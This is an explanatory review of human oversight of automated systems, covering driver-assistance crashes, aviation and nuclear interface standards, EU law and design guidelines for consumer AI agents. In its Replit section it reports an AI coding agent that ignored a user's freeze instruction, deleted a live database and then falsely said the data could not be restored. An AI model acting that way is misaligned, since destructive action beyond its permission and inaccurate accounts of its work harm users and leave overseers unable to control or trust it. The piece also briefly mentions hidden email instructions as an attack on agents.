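Test drivers can be trained and supervised, but Ford sold BlueCruise to anyone with a suitable car and a subscription. The system steers and controls speed on certain highways while the driver watches the road. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) covers two crashes from early 2024. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary vehicle at night, and neither the car nor the driver braked.

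In San Antonio, a Ford travelling at about 75 mph hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane, and the Honda's driver died. A camera on the steering column tracked the Ford driver's eyes, and the car warned him if he looked away from the road for five seconds straight. Any glance back at the road of at least 0.2 seconds reset the timer.

In the final five seconds, the driver looked three times at the central screen, which was showing directions to a charging station, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." The system rated him attentive throughout the five seconds, with medium to high confidence.

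The driver had received two warnings, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. The NTSB calculated that he had spent between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away from the road. A system that added up his glances would have detected this pattern, and Europe's top safety rating already requires such a system. Another warning might not have kept his eyes on the road, since he had gone back to the screen after the last one.

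In Philadelphia, a driver impaired by alcohol hit two stopped cars at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, killing two people. The driver-monitoring camera recorded her as looking through the windscreen throughout the five seconds before the crash, but a still image showed her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators tested another driver looking at a phone in the same position, the system consistently classified the driver as looking at the road. The camera, mounted on the steering column, could see the driver's face but not what was blocking the view.

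Ford's design relied on the driver to compensate for the car's limits. Above 65 mph, the cruise control was designed to ignore stationary vehicles, because it might mistake a sign or bridge for one and brake suddenly. Ford also didn't expect the separate emergency braking system to recognise a stationary car reliably in conditions like these. The owner's manual told drivers to keep their eyes on the road, but didn't mention the 65 mph limit.

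A fuller manual might not have helped much. The NTSB found that both drivers were familiar with the system, and it argues that experience can encourage people to look away, because the car handles so many miles without trouble. It therefore prefers designs that keep the driver involved, such as a system that lets the driver steer a little without switching it off, and that keeps to the lane less precisely so that people can feel its limits.

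The NTSB asked Ford to make the camera system count repeated short glances, detect whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it, and time its alerts to minimise how long drivers look away. It also asked that BlueCruise work only with emergency braking on and limit speeding more strictly. At the time, drivers could use BlueCruise with emergency braking off and set the speed-limiting cruise control up to 20 mph over the limit. For the whole industry, the NTSB called for federal guidelines on partial automation and rules on driver monitoring and crash data.

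Two US organisations that rate partial automation had scored Ford's BlueCruise favourably against its competitors, and the NTSB praised Ford for tracking drivers' eyes and for restricting hands-free driving to suitable highways. The camera was a real improvement on older systems that only checked for a hand on the wheel, but it measured where a driver's eyes were pointing and could not directly measure whether the driver had noticed the car ahead.

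### An instruction that the software didn't enforce

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs programs from instructions in ordinary English. He had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without his permission. The agent nevertheless ran a command that deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. Most of the public information about the incident comes from posts by Lemkin and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad.

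Lemkin's safeguard was a message in a chat window. He meant it as a rule, but the language model processed it as more text to take into account, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete the data. The interface gave him no way to lock the database. A parent who types "don't buy anything until I've spoken to my husband" has the same problem if the booking agent still has the card details.

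The agent also wrongly told Lemkin in the chat that he couldn't restore the data. He tried, and it worked. When he asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had "panicked". The model generated that explanation after the deletion, so it isn't evidence of the cause in the way that a flight recorder's data would be. An interface for undoing an agent's work should get its information from the database and its backups, not from the agent.

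Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that companies leave users to catch agents' mistakes without giving them the means to do so. They note that agents can delete files silently and give misleading reports of their own failures, and they want users to be able to see what an agent is doing without relying on the agent to show them. Lemkin's experience supports their argument, though one incident can't show how common the problem is.

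Masad called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, and that it was working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without it changing anything. Both measures restrict what the agent can do instead of asking it to avoid certain actions. They are also much easier for non-specialists to rely on, because users don't have to know which commands are dangerous.

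### Classifying automation failures

Only some of these accidents began when something broke. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), which reopened the dispute over the lumberjack effect, Skraaning and Jamieson used three aviation events to argue that researchers define automation failure too narrowly.

Skraaning and Jamieson's classification has three categories of failure caused by automation and a fourth for problems that start with people or organisations. When they replied to their critics, they sorted a list of airliner accidents from *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*. The examples below come from that list.

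| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary automation failure | The automation loses a function, for instance because a part breaks or the power fails | Midwest Express 490: ice on the instruments removed the reliable airspeed reading |
| Systemic automation failure | The automation works as programmed, but with bad data, outside the conditions it was designed for, or in a way that hides another fault | Air Transat 236: an automatic system masked a failed component |
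| Human-automation interaction breakdown | The design hides a mode, misleads the user or divides authority badly | Asiana 214: the automation entered an unexpected or hidden mode |
| Human or organisational slip or misconception | Someone turns the automation off by accident, misunderstands it or has too little training | Eastern 401: the crew deactivated automation inadvertently |

Critics objected that the categories overlap. One asked how a systemic failure caused by hidden logic differs from an interaction breakdown caused by a hidden mode. Skraaning and Jamieson answered that designers usually create hidden modes on purpose, even if unwisely, whereas faults in the logic are accidental. The same critic asked how a malfunction that produces inaccurate output differs from automation that misleads its user. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that the automation loses a function in an elementary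 failure, whereas an interaction breakdown comes from a weakness in how it was designed to work with people.

These distinctions depend on what the designer intended, which a pilot can't see and an investigator may struggle to establish. One accident can also belong in several categories. Skraaning and Jamieson list Asiana 214 under both systemic failure and interaction breakdown. The 737 MAX fits both as well, since MCAS acted on bad data and had too much authority for a system whose operation was hidden. BlueCruise was operating beyond what its sensors could handle, which is a systemic failure, and it also assessed the driver's attention incorrectly, which is an interaction breakdown.

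The overlap would be a serious flaw in a system for counting accidents or assigning blame, but it matters less in a classification meant to help researchers design more realistic experiments. The classification has already exposed a gap, since a review of driving experiments found only two that had used a systemic failure. Designers can also use it as a list of things to test. For the booking agent, that would mean trying a broken payment page, a school calendar from the wrong year, and a setting that silently changes what the agent may buy.

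Other researchers would classify automation failures differently. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, propose four classes based on how people and automation interact. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, wants to look at whole systems of people and machines. That approach would suit the Tempe crash, where Uber's staffing mattered as much as its software. Skraaning and Jamieson worry that a definition this broad would cover almost any bad outcome and be impossible to test. They also concede that they don't yet have evidence that people respond differently to each of their categories. Designers would need that evidence before matching a type of display to a type of failure.

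### The flights and drives that ended safely

Investigations occasionally include a success. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same sensor fault. The stick shaker ran for the entire flight, and MCAS pushed the nose down several times. The captain turned off the cutout switches, turned them back on, and, when the problem returned, turned them off again for the rest of the flight. The crew worked through three checklists and landed safely.

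That flight shows that a trained crew could recover with the existing cockpit, but not that most crews would. The NTSB found that even this crew hadn't responded as Boeing assumed. Three flights are enough to discredit an assumption that pilots will respond immediately and correctly, but far too few to estimate how often they will.

The San Antonio data show a smaller success earlier in the drive, when BlueCruise twice switched from hands-free to hands-required mode and told the driver to hold the wheel. He did so within two seconds both times, but soon afterwards he went back to looking at a screen despite a different message. Investigators know this only because Ford happened to have recorded part of the trip.

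Crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise are hard to count. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. Its data programmes weren't designed to report crashes. The NTSB concluded that the federal database of such crashes is probably incomplete, so nobody can calculate a reliable crash rate for BlueCruise or for any of its warnings.

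This also makes it difficult to judge the proposed remedies. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This encouraging result is the company's own assessment of a crash it already knew about. A car that brakes sooner for uncertain objects may also brake for objects that aren't there, which is why Ford made its cruise control ignore stationary vehicles at high speed. Researchers would have to study a new warning over thousands of ordinary drives to find out whether it does more good than harm.

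## Design standards for trained operators

Standards show what regulators and industries consider settled enough to prescribe. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses nuclear plants, and its staff judge control rooms against its *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*. These range from screen labels to the behaviour of automation. They aren't legally binding, and a design that departs from one can still pass.

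The current edition is the fourth revision, by O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues (2026), which came out in January. It adds a section on making a control room's displays and controls work together. Its list of updated sections doesn't include automation, so the guidance on automation is essentially unchanged since 2020.

### One guideline, from task to test

The NRC's first guideline on automation is that the interface should accurately represent the automation, its instruments and controls, and the equipment it operates. The NRC explains this with the example of an automatic controller that keeps the water in a tank at a set level. If the tank starts to leak, the controller pumps in more water to keep the level normal, and the operators may not know anything is wrong. Once the pump can't keep up, the level falls, and they have to work out quickly whether the controller or the tank has failed.

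A designer would start with a task analysis, which breaks the operators' work into tasks and identifies the information and controls each task requires. NRC staff check this analysis, among other activities, using a companion document, O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues' *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012). For the tank, the operators must notice that something is wrong, tell a leak from a broken controller, and decide whether to isolate the tank or run the pump by hand. A gauge showing only the water level wouldn't be enough for any of these tasks.

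The analysis produces a list of things to display. Other guidelines in the same section call for showing the automation's current goal, its progress, and its inputs and their quality. The tank display would therefore show the target level, the actual level, the flow in and out, what the controller is telling the pump to do, and what the pump is doing. An operator could then see when the level is steady only because the pump is working unusually hard. The NRC also wants the overall status visible at a glance, with the details on lower-level screens.

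The NRC then calls for trials in a realistic setting with representative users before the system goes into service, and for tests of how the automation behaves when it fails. For the tank, crews might face a leak in one simulator run, a failed controller in another and a faulty level sensor in a third. If they kept confusing the leak with the failed controller, the display would need more work even if it contained every item on the list. The guideline sets no time limit for the diagnosis, so the designers would have to derive one from how fast the tank empties.

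A booking agent can hide a problem in the same way. As fares rise, it might keep the Lisbon trip under €3,000 by choosing worse and worse flights. The screen would still read "Within budget", which is equivalent to the steady water level.

### What the NRC changes with the level

The NRC divides automation into five levels and adds requirements for three of them. Its general rules on displays and controls apply wherever there is automation.

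| Level | Who does what | What the interface should add |
|---|---|---|
| Manual operation | Operators do everything | Nothing |
| Shared operation | Operators and automation each do some tasks | Whatever the two need to coordinate, such as a notice that one must wait for the other |
| Operation by consent | Automation acts when operators tell it to | The status of all its tasks, the information needed to authorise the next one, and the options with their implications |
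| Operation by exception | Automation runs essentially alone until it meets a specified situation | The reason it stopped, the information needed to judge the problem, and the options with their implications |
| Autonomous operation | Automation runs alone, and operators monitor it and act as backup where possible | Nothing specific to this level |

Operation by consent is similar to how an AI agent works with approval prompts, but the NRC expects more than a yes-or-no question. At each stopping point, operators may be able to continue, return to an earlier task or skip one. On a payment page, the parent would be able to go back to choosing a hotel without losing the flights.

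The lack of guidance for the highest levels of autonomy is a problem because keeping people involved is hardest when they have little to do. In its general principles, the NRC favours active users over passive monitors, but there is little detail on how to achieve this in a system that runs by itself.

The guidance also covers changing the level of automation during use. Some new reactors start up in a series of automatic sequences, and the automation stops after each one so that an operator can check the result and authorise the next. Operators could also have the option of letting it continue unless something unexpected happens. The NRC calls all adjustable autonomy "adaptive" automation, even when the operator makes the change.

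If the system makes the change, it should warn operators early enough for them to override it, identify what triggered it, and confirm when it has happened. A similar rule applies to automatic changes of mode. Pilots of the 737 MAX had to infer that MCAS was active from the movement of the trim wheel and how heavy the controls felt.

### The evidence behind the rules

The NRC develops its human-factors guidance in four steps. It analyses what its reviewers need, assembles a technical basis and drafts the guidance, sends it for peer review, and publishes it. O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues (2010) summarised the technical basis for the automation rules in *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems*. They described automation along six dimensions: its level, the functions it performs, the processes it uses, its modes, how flexibly people and machines can exchange tasks, and its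 reliability. They reviewed research on how each dimension affects people and turned the results into general principles and specific guidelines.

They acknowledged weaknesses in that research. Many of the studies had students doing fairly simple tasks on desktop computers. Researchers had studied interfaces to automation much less than trust or levels of automation, and their work on interfaces was mostly very general. Many experiments also changed the level of automation and the automated function at the same time, which made the two effects hard to separate.

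The tank guideline therefore rests more on a sensible argument than on proof that such displays help crews find leaks. This matters less because the designers still have to test the display with operators. A guideline can be useful if it suggests plausible designs and testing then reveals the bad ones.

The NRC's advice on how much to automate is harder to defend. The NRC warns that automating situation assessment or response planning lowers situation awareness and makes it harder to recover from failures. This pattern, called the lumberjack effect, is disputed, and licensed operators' situation awareness scores at Halden had risen with more automation. The NRC also credits adaptive automation with helping people recover from failures, but a later NRC research letter found relatively few guidelines for deciding who should do what in adaptive systems or for designing them in detail.

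In 2010, O'Hara and colleagues noted that designers lacked a method for choosing the right combination of level, modes and flexibility. The NRC recommends comparing the alternatives in realistic simulations of the whole system, an approach that suits companies with a full-scale simulator.

### What makes the detail possible

Designers of nuclear control rooms know who will use them. The operators hold licences, follow written procedures and work on one plant with a limited set of equipment. The designers can therefore list the tasks in advance and test the interface on similar operators.

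Designers can also rely on training. The NRC expects operators to learn how automation works largely through training and experience, with the interface reinforcing what they learn. Training should cover the system's limits, how to monitor it, how to recognise a failure and how to take over. Operators should experience failures in a simulator, practise the manual tasks that the automation normally does, and have their trust in the system measured. Most of this is training in how to supervise a system, which users of consumer products rarely get.

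For the same reason, the automation guidelines don't specify different displays for novices and experts. They are written for qualified operators. Their closest adjustment for the individual is letting users choose how much detail to see when an explanation is long.

This approach is harder to apply to new reactor designs. The NRC wrote its 2012 review model for large light-water reactors, the type that makes up the existing US fleet. According to the NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026), some new plants may be highly automated, have no traditional control room and need few or no people on site. Some may have no licensed operators. Because users and their tasks vary across these designs, NRC staff can now draw up a separate review plan for each application that focuses on the parts of the design most important to safety. The interim guidance describes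 the new approach as based on process and methods "rather than prescriptive guidance".

### Airlines that gave up fixed levels

Airline pilots are also licensed and extensively trained, but their use of automation has proved hard to standardise. A working group of US regulators and industry experts examined accidents, incidents, observations of normal flights and interviews for a report the FAA published in 2013. It found that airline policies ranged from letting pilots use whatever automation they considered appropriate to requiring the highest level possible. Airlines flying the same type of aircraft had markedly different policies.

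Jamieson and Skraaning's airline example comes from the working group's report. The airlines used a fixed hierarchy of levels in training and on real flights, then replaced it with a free choice of automatic features.

Some airlines also had a policy that pilots who didn't understand what the automation was doing should switch all of it off. The working group thought this could be too simple, because in some aircraft it may be better to disconnect the autopilot and leave the automatic throttle on. An emergency button in another product that turns everything off has the same weakness if some of the automation is still doing something useful.

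The finding on levels comes mainly from interviews, and the report doesn't give the number of airlines or compare their safety before and after the change. It is still valuable evidence, because these airlines had used fixed levels in daily operations and had no obvious reason to abandon a policy that worked.

The working group also found limits to what training and procedures can do. Investigators had cited mode selection errors in 27% of the accidents the group reviewed. Some airlines required pilots to call out every mode change, but observations of normal flights showed that following the procedures didn't fully protect crews from confusion. The crews who avoided confusion worked out beforehand what a mode would do. A display that names only the current mode gives them little help in predicting this.

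Even qualified pilots needed time to learn a particular system. In a Boeing survey that the working group cites, 61% of airline pilots reported repeated difficulty with the flight-management system during their first six months on a new type of aircraft, and 62% took between three and twelve months of regular flying to feel comfortable with it. A standard written for "a trained pilot" can hide this difference between domain expertise and experience with a particular system.

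Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, instead sorts AI into levels by its relationship with the human user. At level 1 it assists the user, at level 2 it works with the user as part of a team, and at level 3 it acts with much more independence. EASA's detailed guidance on machine learning, last revised in 2024, covers only the first two levels.

Level 2 is divided into cooperation and collaboration. In cooperation, the AI carries out tasks assigned to it in advance, and the user monitors it. In collaboration, the user and the AI work towards a shared goal and can redistribute tasks as the situation changes, so the interface also has to support a shared understanding of what is happening. In November 2025, EASA began turning this work into formal regulation with a first set of proposals. Like the NRC, EASA offers designers the least guidance at the highest level of autonomy, and it assumes in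 its levels that users have aviation training.

### Medical devices and untrained users

Medical-device rules have to cover surgeons and nurses as well as patients who inject themselves at home. The international standard for usability engineering, IEC 62366-1 (2015, amended 2020), requires manufacturers to describe the intended users and where they will use the device, identify how mistakes could cause harm, and test the interface during development and again at the end. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance on human factors sets out similar steps.

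The FDA recommends a final test with at least 15 people from each group of users with different abilities or responsibilities. A company selling an infusion pump for both hospitals and homes couldn't rely on results from nurses alone. Participants should get the same training as real users, which may be none. Expertise therefore affects who is tested and how they are prepared, and the results may lead to a different interface. Neither document ties its requirements to a scale of autonomy.

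This shows that a standard can cover non-specialist users by prescribing a test instead of a display. But a test with 15 people will usually miss rare problems. If a display confuses one user in ten, there is a 79% chance that at least one of 15 independent participants will have trouble with it. If it confuses one in a hundred, the chance falls to 14%. The test also works best when the manufacturer can list the tasks in advance, which is feasible for an infusion pump but not for a general-purpose AI agent that can receive almost any request.

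### Defence: general requirements and heavier training

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, offers designers the *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, by McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues. The guide organises research on automation under ten themes, including observability, predictability and directability, the three properties at the centre of coactive design. It provides general interface requirements and a structured interview. Engineers use the interview to find out how people do the work, then adapt the requirements to that work.

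Engineers can therefore account for both autonomy and expertise, but they have to work out the differences themselves. The guide is based on a literature search from 2016 and 2017, before AI agents built on language models existed. The interviews may be less dated than the research summary because they draw on people who do the job now.

For weapons, the level of autonomy is also a political question. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a review for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes three ways for people to keep control: restricting the weapon itself, for example to certain types of target; restricting where it operates; and supervising it during use. The first two resemble the budget and the list of acceptable airports that a parent sets before an agent starts. The interface matters most for supervision, especially of a remote weapon,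 because the operator may know its surroundings only from the screen.

Puscas expects interfaces to become more complex, and training more demanding, as weapons gain autonomy. This seems to conflict with Feng and colleagues' observer role, in which the user has only a log and an off-switch, but the two are compatible if the user has fewer controls and more to understand. An operator with a single "abort" button still needs to know what the weapon has identified, how reliable that identification is and how much time is left.

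Systems that keep learning after delivery are a particular problem because training can become outdated. Puscas also doubts that dashboards explaining the AI's reasoning will solve this problem, since they give the operator something else to interpret. Her report draws on existing research, much of it about ordinary automation, and on interviews with eight experts. She makes a reasonable case for more training but doesn't test how much would be enough.

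### How space companies choose a level

These documents mostly help designers once they have an idea of how autonomous the system will be. To find out how companies choose a level of autonomy, Smith, Mott and Williams interviewed five space-robotics professionals, each from a different company, for *Robot, Take the Joystick* (2024). Most were engineers who had become managers or executives.

Physical limits determined the level of autonomy in some cases. One mission's robot had to act alone because its operations lasted only a few minutes, while the communication delay was an hour or more. However, computers built for space are often too weak to run complex software, which leaves difficult decisions to people on the ground. Several companies also planned to start new robots at a low level of autonomy and raise it after gathering data in space.

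Cost mattered a great deal, but the interviewees disagreed about its effect. One said developing autonomy for an expensive mission could mean "spending $100 to save a nickel". Others expected autonomy to pay off later, particularly if they could reuse the software or avoid keeping trained staff on hand for rare events.

Some design choices were based more on people's feelings than on performance. One company let humans abort its robot's operations because this increased trust in the system, even though aborting at the wrong moment could make things more dangerous. Another gave astronauts tasks the system didn't need them to do, so that they would feel involved during a long mission. The interviewee who described these tasks also worried about operators "grabbing the stick and going haywire" and using up the fuel.

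Besides labelling an abort button of this kind, the interface should show what aborting would do at that moment and perhaps offer a safer way to pause. Smith and colleagues recommend keeping people as supervisors but restricting direct intervention to situations that require it. They also suggest that software check human decisions made under pressure.

The five interviews show that a company may choose the level of autonomy before anyone has analysed the operator's task. The interface designer then has to work with a decision based on signal delays, budgets or what customers find reassuring. Five interviews can't show how common these reasons are, and only one of the interviewees had worked as a spacecraft operator.

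### What European law asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes some of these ideas legal duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or exam marking. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override the system's output, and stop the system.

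The Act doesn't specify which display or control would achieve this at a given level of autonomy, leaving that to technical standards and developers. Developers can't choose who will oversee the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A company that puts an untrained employee in front of an approval screen could therefore break the law even if the screen is well designed.

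Neither knowing about automation bias nor being competent at the task reliably prevents it. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. An organisation would have stronger evidence that its oversight works if it planted errors and measured how many its overseers caught.

The EU has moved to postpone the start of the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

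The Act's duty to appoint competent overseers doesn't apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A travel company that used a high-risk system to screen job applicants would have to appoint a trained person to oversee it, but a parent who uses an agent to book a holiday has no such duty, and nobody has to make sure that the parent can supervise the agent.

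## Design guidelines for products used by the public

People can already buy AI agents that book trips for them. OpenAI's Dots are assistants inside ChatGPT that keep working between conversations, each with its own computer. Meta's Muse does similar work through a phone app, a website or WhatsApp. Muse had passed 11 million users in the United States and Canada by 9 November 2026 (Ingham, 2026, *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks*). It reached the UK two weeks later, where it could deal directly with companies including easyJet. We don't know how many people use Dots, but on 2 December OpenAI extended them from Pro subscribers to those on its cheaper Plus plan.

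A nuclear control room's designers can count on a licensed operator. The designers of Dots and Muse can count on someone over 18.

### What a new user can control

Two technology reporters found new AI agents easy to start using. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) describes tapping the Dots tab in the ChatGPT app, finishing the setup and then receiving useful observations without typing anything else. *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse* (Bell, 2026) reports "very little learning curve". These impressions cover only the first few days and don't show whether people can catch either agent's mistakes.

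Dots have controls for all four jobs of the interface: setting limits, showing what the agent is doing, asking, and handing over. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains that users can choose what a dot may do alone, review its work and pause it at any time. Ortiz describes a new activity view where users can monitor, stop or redirect background tasks, and a payment feature that needs their approval. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes custom rules, which users write, and a separate check before a dot acts.

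Meta and OpenAI have made different choices about how long a permission lasts. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that Meta requires a new approval for every purchase, even when the user has already connected the shop and saved a card. Muse also checks with the user before it sends an email, according to Faisal's *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent in the UK* (2026). Signing in to a website through a ChatGPT dot takes only one approval. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that the dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies.

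Approving one sign-in can therefore give access to much more than the task requires. A parent who lets a dot into an airline account to check the baggage allowance has probably also let it reach the page for changing flights. A separate safeguard, such as a custom rule or OpenAI's own check, has to stop it from changing them. The sign-in prompt would be more informative if it listed what someone signed in to that account can do.

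Journalists are already advising users who have had no training. Xcelcor tells readers to check four things before approving a login: which websites the dot may open, which password manager it uses, what it remembers, and whether its work trains OpenAI's models. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* advises people to write their own rules before they start. Its writer is happy for AI to find a cheaper internet deal but not to sign up with a new provider.

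That is a sensible line to draw, but people may not draw such lines well for themselves. In Yan's experiment with people outside the software industry, those who wrote their own rules got the least protection. OpenAI's separate check might make up for some of this, but Yan's study didn't test Dots.

Meta has published more about the protections that users never see. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), by a Meta vice-president, describes an agent that runs in an isolated part of its own cloud computer and never receives the user's real passwords. It can interact with the outside world only through a program called Sentinel, which it can't override. Meta designed the system assuming that the agent may be under attack, for example from instructions hidden in an email. The company pays outside researchers up to $300,000 for reporting flaws, and concedes that Muse "can and will still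 make mistakes".

These protections suit non-specialist users because they work without anyone's attention, but they are aimed mainly at theft and manipulation. If a system books a family's flights for the wrong week, the 'airline, the purchase and the card are all legitimate, and the parent is still the person most likely to know that the dates are wrong. Designers need guidance on how to help the parent notice the mistake.

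### General guidelines from Microsoft, Google and ISO

The best-known guidance predates products like these. In 2019, Amershi, Weld, Horvitz and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, published *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*. They collected more than 150 recommendations from research and industry and reduced them to 18 short instructions, grouped by when they apply.

At the start, a product should make clear what it can do and how well. During use, it should time its services to suit the situation, show relevant information, respect social norms and avoid reinforcing biases. When it is wrong, users should be able to summon, dismiss and correct it, and find out why it acted as it did. It should do less when their goal is unclear. Over time, it should remember recent exchanges, learn from the user and change cautiously. It should also invite feedback, show what effect the user's actions will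 have, offer overall controls and announce changes.

Forty-nine design practitioners then looked for examples of the guidelines in 20 popular products, such as music services, navigation apps and voice assistants. They gave 785 examples, of which 313 showed a product following a guideline and 277 showed a product violating one. They rated 89 as neutral and judged that the guideline did not apply in the other 106. So the guidelines helped designers find problems in a wide range of products, at least when the designers were looking for them.

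Most of these products made suggestions or carried out short commands. A bad song recommendation wastes a few seconds of the listener's time. The guidelines don't change with the product's level of autonomy or the user's expertise, and Amershi and colleagues accepted that high-risk products such as partly automated cars might need more guidance. "Support efficient correction" is good advice for the Lisbon agent before it pays for the flights, but it is nearly useless an hour later, when the airline won't refund them. Microsoft later added a library of design patterns (reusable solutions with examples) and a tool for anticipating how a language product might fail.

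Google's *People + AI Guidebook* also appeared in 2019, and Google reorganised it around 23 patterns in 2021. It gives more help with choosing a level of autonomy, advising designers to automate more when the risk is low, increase automation in phases, let users supervise it, and return control to them when the automation fails. For the family trip, that might mean letting the agent choose seats from the first day and book hotels after a few good bookings. The guidebook doesn't specify how many would be enough.

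Google's guidance also contains one of the few specific pieces of advice about lay users. Google warns that showing confidence as a percentage is risky because it assumes that people understand probability. Designers can instead show categories such as "high" and "low", or several alternatives, and should consider whether to show confidence at all. This is more useful to a designer than an instruction to "be transparent", but the designer still has to find out whether "high confidence" makes a parent check the dates less carefully. Showing several alternatives may also be risky, since the radiologists who saw five ranked diagnoses followed wrong ones more often than those who saw just one.

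The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers the widest range of systems, from robots and self-driving vehicles to smart buildings and software that adapts without the user noticing. Its technical report 9241-810 (2020), on the ergonomics of robotic, intelligent and autonomous systems, deliberately goes beyond levels of automation to cover problems such as conflicts between intelligent systems in the same home. As a technical report, it provides information and sets no requirements, so companies have nothing to comply with. It is more useful for deciding which standards to write than for designing a specific interface, such as a payment page.

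### Fourteen principles for AI agents

A group at Carnegie Mellon University wrote the most recent of these sets specifically for agents. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the 2019 guidelines suit bounded tasks such as search and recommendations but don't fully cover agents that share control with people for long periods, remember them between sessions and fail in more complicated ways.

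The researchers searched the Association for Computing Machinery's digital library for papers published since 2019 whose titles contained "human-agent" or both "agent" and "design". They found 216, kept 106 after screening, and sorted the findings into 15 themes. They dropped one theme that was about the design process, which left 14 principles.

| Stage | What designers should do |
|---|---|
| Initially | Set accurate expectations; make the agent only as human-like as the task requires; establish what kind of relationship it offers, with a learning period before it acts |
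| During use | Negotiate shared control; make its intentions visible; use suitable social cues; limit unrequested interruptions |
| Over time | Adapt to the user's changing state; remember goals and values as well as actions; prevent unhealthy dependency; behave consistently |
| When things go wrong | Share the work of repair between user and agent; match the recovery to the kind of failure; explain the mistake and acknowledge it |

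The researchers rank consistency above accuracy because people can adapt to predictable errors. A booking agent that always forgets baggage fees may be easier to use than one that forgets them on one trip in ten, because the user learns to add them. The researchers also want agents to respond to requests by default and rarely interrupt. OpenAI advertises the opposite in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, where dots "find ways to help before you ask". Such unrequested notifications won over Ortiz, who had been sceptical of agents, so the limit on interruptions may be too strict, or it may depend on how good the suggestions are.

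Zhu and colleagues advise designers to match the depth of an explanation to the complexity of the task and the user's expertise. Too much explanation wastes time, and too little erodes trust. But they don't explain how to measure expertise, which depths to choose from or how to tell when the chosen depth is wrong. They also don't distinguish domain expertise from experience with the system. A travel agent who is new to dots could need a short explanation of the fares and a long one of the product.

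The evidence the researchers cite for this principle is also inconclusive. One study found that explanations improve people's performance most in complex systems, and another found that a structured plan helps people understand an agent. A third found that implicit communication can improve results while leaving people with a poorer understanding. As the researchers describe them, none of these studies compared novices with experts.

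Two studies listed under other principles together suggest that a product could infer expertise from behaviour instead of asking for it. In one, teams achieved better results when agents updated their estimate of a person's expertise from observed performance. In the other, users were less frustrated when an agent fitted its wording to what it had learned about their knowledge. A booking agent would need to infer expertise carefully, because a parent who approves every request quickly might be an expert or might not be reading the requests.

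The choice of papers also limits how widely the principles apply. Negotiation was the largest specific domain, with 14 papers, followed by education with ten and health with nine. Many of the studies tested scripted agents from before language models. The title search would also have missed most research on automation in human-factors journals, including the simulator experiments on recovering from failure. Zhu and colleagues reply that their principles describe the relationship between people and agents, which doesn't depend on the technology. That is plausible for setting expectations but less convincing for explanations because, unlike a scripted agent, a modern one can fluently justify a wrong answer.

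To show that the principles are practical, three evaluators used them to inspect nine products, spending about an hour and a half on each. They tried each product first as a new user and then as a returning one, and rated it on each principle from −2 (violated) to +2 (followed). At the high end, ChatGPT averaged 1.14, Anthropic's Claude chat assistant 0.64 and Claude Code 0.43. At the low end, Character.ai, a companionship app, averaged −0.36 and Consensus, an education product, −0.31. The products scored lowest on preventing unhealthy dependency, with an average of −1.22.

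The exercise identified weaknesses, such as poor onboarding, that a test of an agent's abilities would miss, but its scores are rough. Each published rating came from one evaluator, and changing one principle from violated to followed would move a product's average by about 0.29 if all 14 applied, which is more than the gap between Claude's chat assistant and Claude Code. Ninety minutes is also a short time to judge a long-term relationship. The evaluators were human-computer interaction researchers, so the ratings don't show what a parent would notice.

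### What car regulators specify

Regulators have been much more specific about driver assistance, even though drivers don't have to be trained to supervise automation. Countries that apply the United Nations' vehicle regulations, including the EU's members, the UK and Japan, check new models against them before sale. The United States doesn't apply them.

UN Regulation No. 79 covers steering, including systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver holds the wheel. If the driver lets go, the car must show a visual warning within 15 seconds. Within 30 seconds, the hands or wheel pictured in the warning must turn red and a sound must start. If the driver still hasn't taken hold, the system must switch itself off within another 30 seconds and sound a different alarm for at least five seconds, or until the driver takes the wheel. Testers drive the car on a track, let go of the wheel and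 time the warnings.

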